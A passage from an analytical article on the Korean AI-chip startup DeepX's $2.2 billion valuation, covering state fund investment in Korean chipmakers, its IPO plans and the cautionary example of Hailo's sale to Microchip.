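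The data-centre companies are a poor comparison for DeepX because they need to sell far fewer chips to far fewer customers. FuriosaAI expects to make 20,000 of its accelerators in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. Its announcement doesn't include a price or revenue, but if the 2026 output all sold at an assumed $10,000 each, it would bring in $200 million. DeepX would have to sell 1.7 million modules to match that. FuriosaAI also says that large companies, including LG Group and Samsung SDS, already run services on its chip.

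Hailo, which also makes chips for devices, was worth more than twice as much as DeepX in spring 2024. By the end of July 2026, DeepX was about to sign a deal valuing it at $2.2 billion, and Hailo was worth at most a few per cent of that.

Hailo's fall also shows that a startup's valuation can stay high long after the facts stop supporting it. According to Globes, one shareholder, Delek Automotive, still valued its investment in Hailo at 197 million shekels at the end of March 2026, and announced in June that it would write off most of it. The valuation behind the planned merger was several times too high, even though, according to CTech, it was based on offers from several SPACs and reduced by about 26 per cent to account for delays and limits on selling the shares.

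### The Korean state's money

Korea's government is now one of the largest investors in the country's AI chip companies. In September 2025 it announced the National Growth Fund, which is to invest more than 150 trillion won in strategic industries over five years, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). The commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said in May 2026 that more than 50 trillion won would go to AI and chips, Money Today reported.

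The fund supplied 250 billion won, or 41 per cent, of Rebellions' March round, and $280 million, or 45 per cent, of FuriosaAI's October round. A single investor supplying that much of a round almost certainly affects the price. Without the fund, both companies would have had to raise less or find other investors, perhaps at a lower valuation.

A state fund may also accept a lower return, because it wants a domestic chip industry as well as a profit. For an investor who pays 3.14 trillion won today and wants 30 per cent a year, DeepX would need to be worth 9 trillion won in 2030. An investor who accepts 15 per cent can pay 5.1 trillion won on the same forecast. Private investors can then follow at the higher price, partly because they expect the state to support the company again. FuriosaAI credits the fund with helping to speed up its funding round.

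Support for Korean industry is probably only part of the reason investors back the country's AI chip companies. Foreign investors, who have no duty to provide that support, put $110 million into FuriosaAI's round. Existing shareholders put in another $125 million, including $22 million from the state-owned Korea Development Bank.

There is no public sign that the fund has invested in DeepX directly. DeepX was in talks with the government in April, but in September Financial News did not mention the fund among the investors. In May, Money Today listed Rebellions and the language-model company Upstage as the fund's first two direct investments, with FuriosaAI as the likely third.

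The state may still affect DeepX's price in other ways. If appraisers used Rebellions' valuation as a comparison, the state's willingness to invest at that valuation would have influenced DeepX's. The Korea Development Bank has also held DeepX shares since Series B. In May, SkyLake, DeepX's second-largest shareholder, became one of 11 firms chosen to manage the fund's indirect investments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized*. The 11 firms are to raise a combined 2.44 trillion won. SkyLake could invest some of its share in DeepX, though nothing published so far indicates that it has.

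DeepX has had some official support, but the trade ministry left it out of a national project to develop on-device AI chips that includes Hyundai and LG Electronics, according to ZDNet Korea's *딥엑스, ‘K-AI칩’ 기대주에서 시장 안착 시험대로… 냉정한 현장 평가 넘을까*. The project would have given DeepX a chance to prove its chips with several large manufacturers at once.

### Korea first, perhaps America later

Series D investors can get their money back only by selling their shares, and a stock market listing is the usual way. DeepX's first choice is the Korean market. Cho, the finance chief, told reporters in April that the company could later add a US listing using American depositary receipts, certificates that trade in New York and represent shares held in Korea.

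Reports conflict on whether DeepX has chosen Morgan Stanley as an underwriter, a bank that prepares a listing, helps set the price and sells the shares. Financial News reported that DeepX chose the bank as lead underwriter in September 2025. But in April 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that DeepX would select its underwriters only after closing the funding round and switching to international accounting standards, and S&P Global gave a similar order of events.

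Caproasia's *South Korea AI Semiconductor Startup DEEPX Plans IPO in 2027* says Morgan Stanley was hired for the fundraising round. The bank may well have found investors for Series D without yet having a formal role in the listing, though it would be a natural candidate for that role.

The same article gives 2027 as the planned year for the listing. That looks tight if DeepX keeps raising money until the end of 2026 and only then picks its underwriters, because it would still have to finish the accounts, pass the exchange's review and find buyers for the shares. Waiting until 2028 could also let DeepX show investors actual sales of the DX-M2, whose first production shipments would come after a mid-2027 listing.

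Market sentiment also matters, and Korean share prices fell sharply in the summer of 2026. Within two months of its June launch, a new public fund that feeds the National Growth Fund dropped below the price savers had paid, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sold Out Immediately After Launch but Lost Principal in Two Months*. Such funds create some demand for shares in companies like DeepX. According to Financial News' *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026), this one is to invest 60 per cent of its 600 billion won in strategic industries, and at least a tenth of that in companies that list on KOSDAQ, Korea's market for younger firms, on the strength of their technology. That tenth is at least 36 billion won, which is useful but small next to DeepX's valuation of 3 trillion won.

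The main benefit of a listing for outsiders would be the prospectus, which would normally include several years of audited accounts and describe the main customers, the risks and the planned use of the money. Readers could see how much of the order book DeepX had delivered, how much it depended on Baidu or a few distributors, and how quickly it was spending cash. The description of the share classes should also show what Series D investors received besides ordinary ownership.

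DeepX could report a large loss for 2026 partly because its valuation quadrupled. Under the new accounting standards, companies often have to record preferred shares that investors can convert or redeem as debt, at least in part. When the company's value rises, that debt grows, and the increase is recorded as a loss. Readers would need to separate that part of the loss from the money DeepX spent on chips and staff.

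### The bet that Hailo lost

Investors can point to progress. In little more than a year, DeepX went from no chips in production to 88 orders, and some early customers ordered again. Its chip is competitive with Hailo's in independent tests. The Next Web's *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre* (2026) interprets the higher price as a sign that investors expect the company to turn its idea into sales.

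On 12 November, Intel signed a memorandum of understanding to make its OpenVINO software, which prepares AI models for different chips, work with DeepX's NPUs, 권 reported. The two companies are considering robots in which an Intel processor controls movement and a DeepX chip analyses camera images. DeepX has proposed a similar combination to AMD. Neither arrangement includes an order, but support in OpenVINO would let many developers try DeepX's chip without first learning DeepX's tools.

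The investors don't need to think success is likely. If they see a one-in-five chance that DeepX will be worth 25 trillion won in 2030, and assume it will otherwise be worthless, their expected return is still about 12 per cent a year. But at ten times sales, a value of 25 trillion won would require annual sales of 2.5 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion. It is hard to imagine the DX-M1 alone selling that much, so the investors are largely betting on the DX-M2 and whatever follows it.

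The sceptics' best evidence is Hailo. In March 2026 ZDNet Korea described it as the world leader in edge AI chips by market share, and called the gap between the two companies the most practical threat to DeepX. Kim Gwi-young, Hailo's head in Korea, said in the same article that the market was opening in earnest. Four months later Hailo sold itself to Microchip for a small fraction of what it had raised. Hailo had raised over $350 million and had more than 100 customers, by Microchip's count, but struggled to earn significant revenue, according to Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026).

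Hailo also had a well-regarded chip, a long list of partners and many customers in East Asia, especially China. Almost everyone Globes spoke to praised its technology and engineers. Several sources blamed its troubles on the cost of each new generation of chips and on a market that had grown much more slowly than the forecasts behind its funding. If they are right, a good chip and a growing number of orders were not enough to prevent those troubles, and may not be enough for DeepX.

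ZDNet Korea adds two concerns specific to DeepX. An unnamed person in the chip industry said that some customers who had evaluated the DX-M1 found its software not yet ready for immediate use, although it was improving. This is one anonymous opinion from March, and DeepX updates its software about every two months. Large manufacturers also increasingly design their own chips, which could turn DeepX's best potential customers into competitors. That problem is harder to fix, because a company that buys millions of chips has the most to gain from designing its own.

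Hailo's collapse can also be read as good news for DeepX. One of Globes' sources said that Hailo had built a product for a market that would eventually come. If that market arrives between 2027 and 2030, DeepX will have a newer chip ready for it and one fewer independent rival. But Microchip plans to use Hailo's technology in drones, industrial robots and smart cameras, and can offer it to customers along with the other parts they buy.

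DeepX has more money than Hailo had at the end. In January 2026 Hailo was borrowing from a shareholder at 1.5 per cent a month, almost 20 per cent a year, according to CTech. DeepX had secured more than 300 billion won by September. The DX-M2 takes about half of that, and the rest has to cover salaries, software, sales offices and work on the DX-M3 until the DX-M2 brings in revenue, in late 2027 at the earliest.
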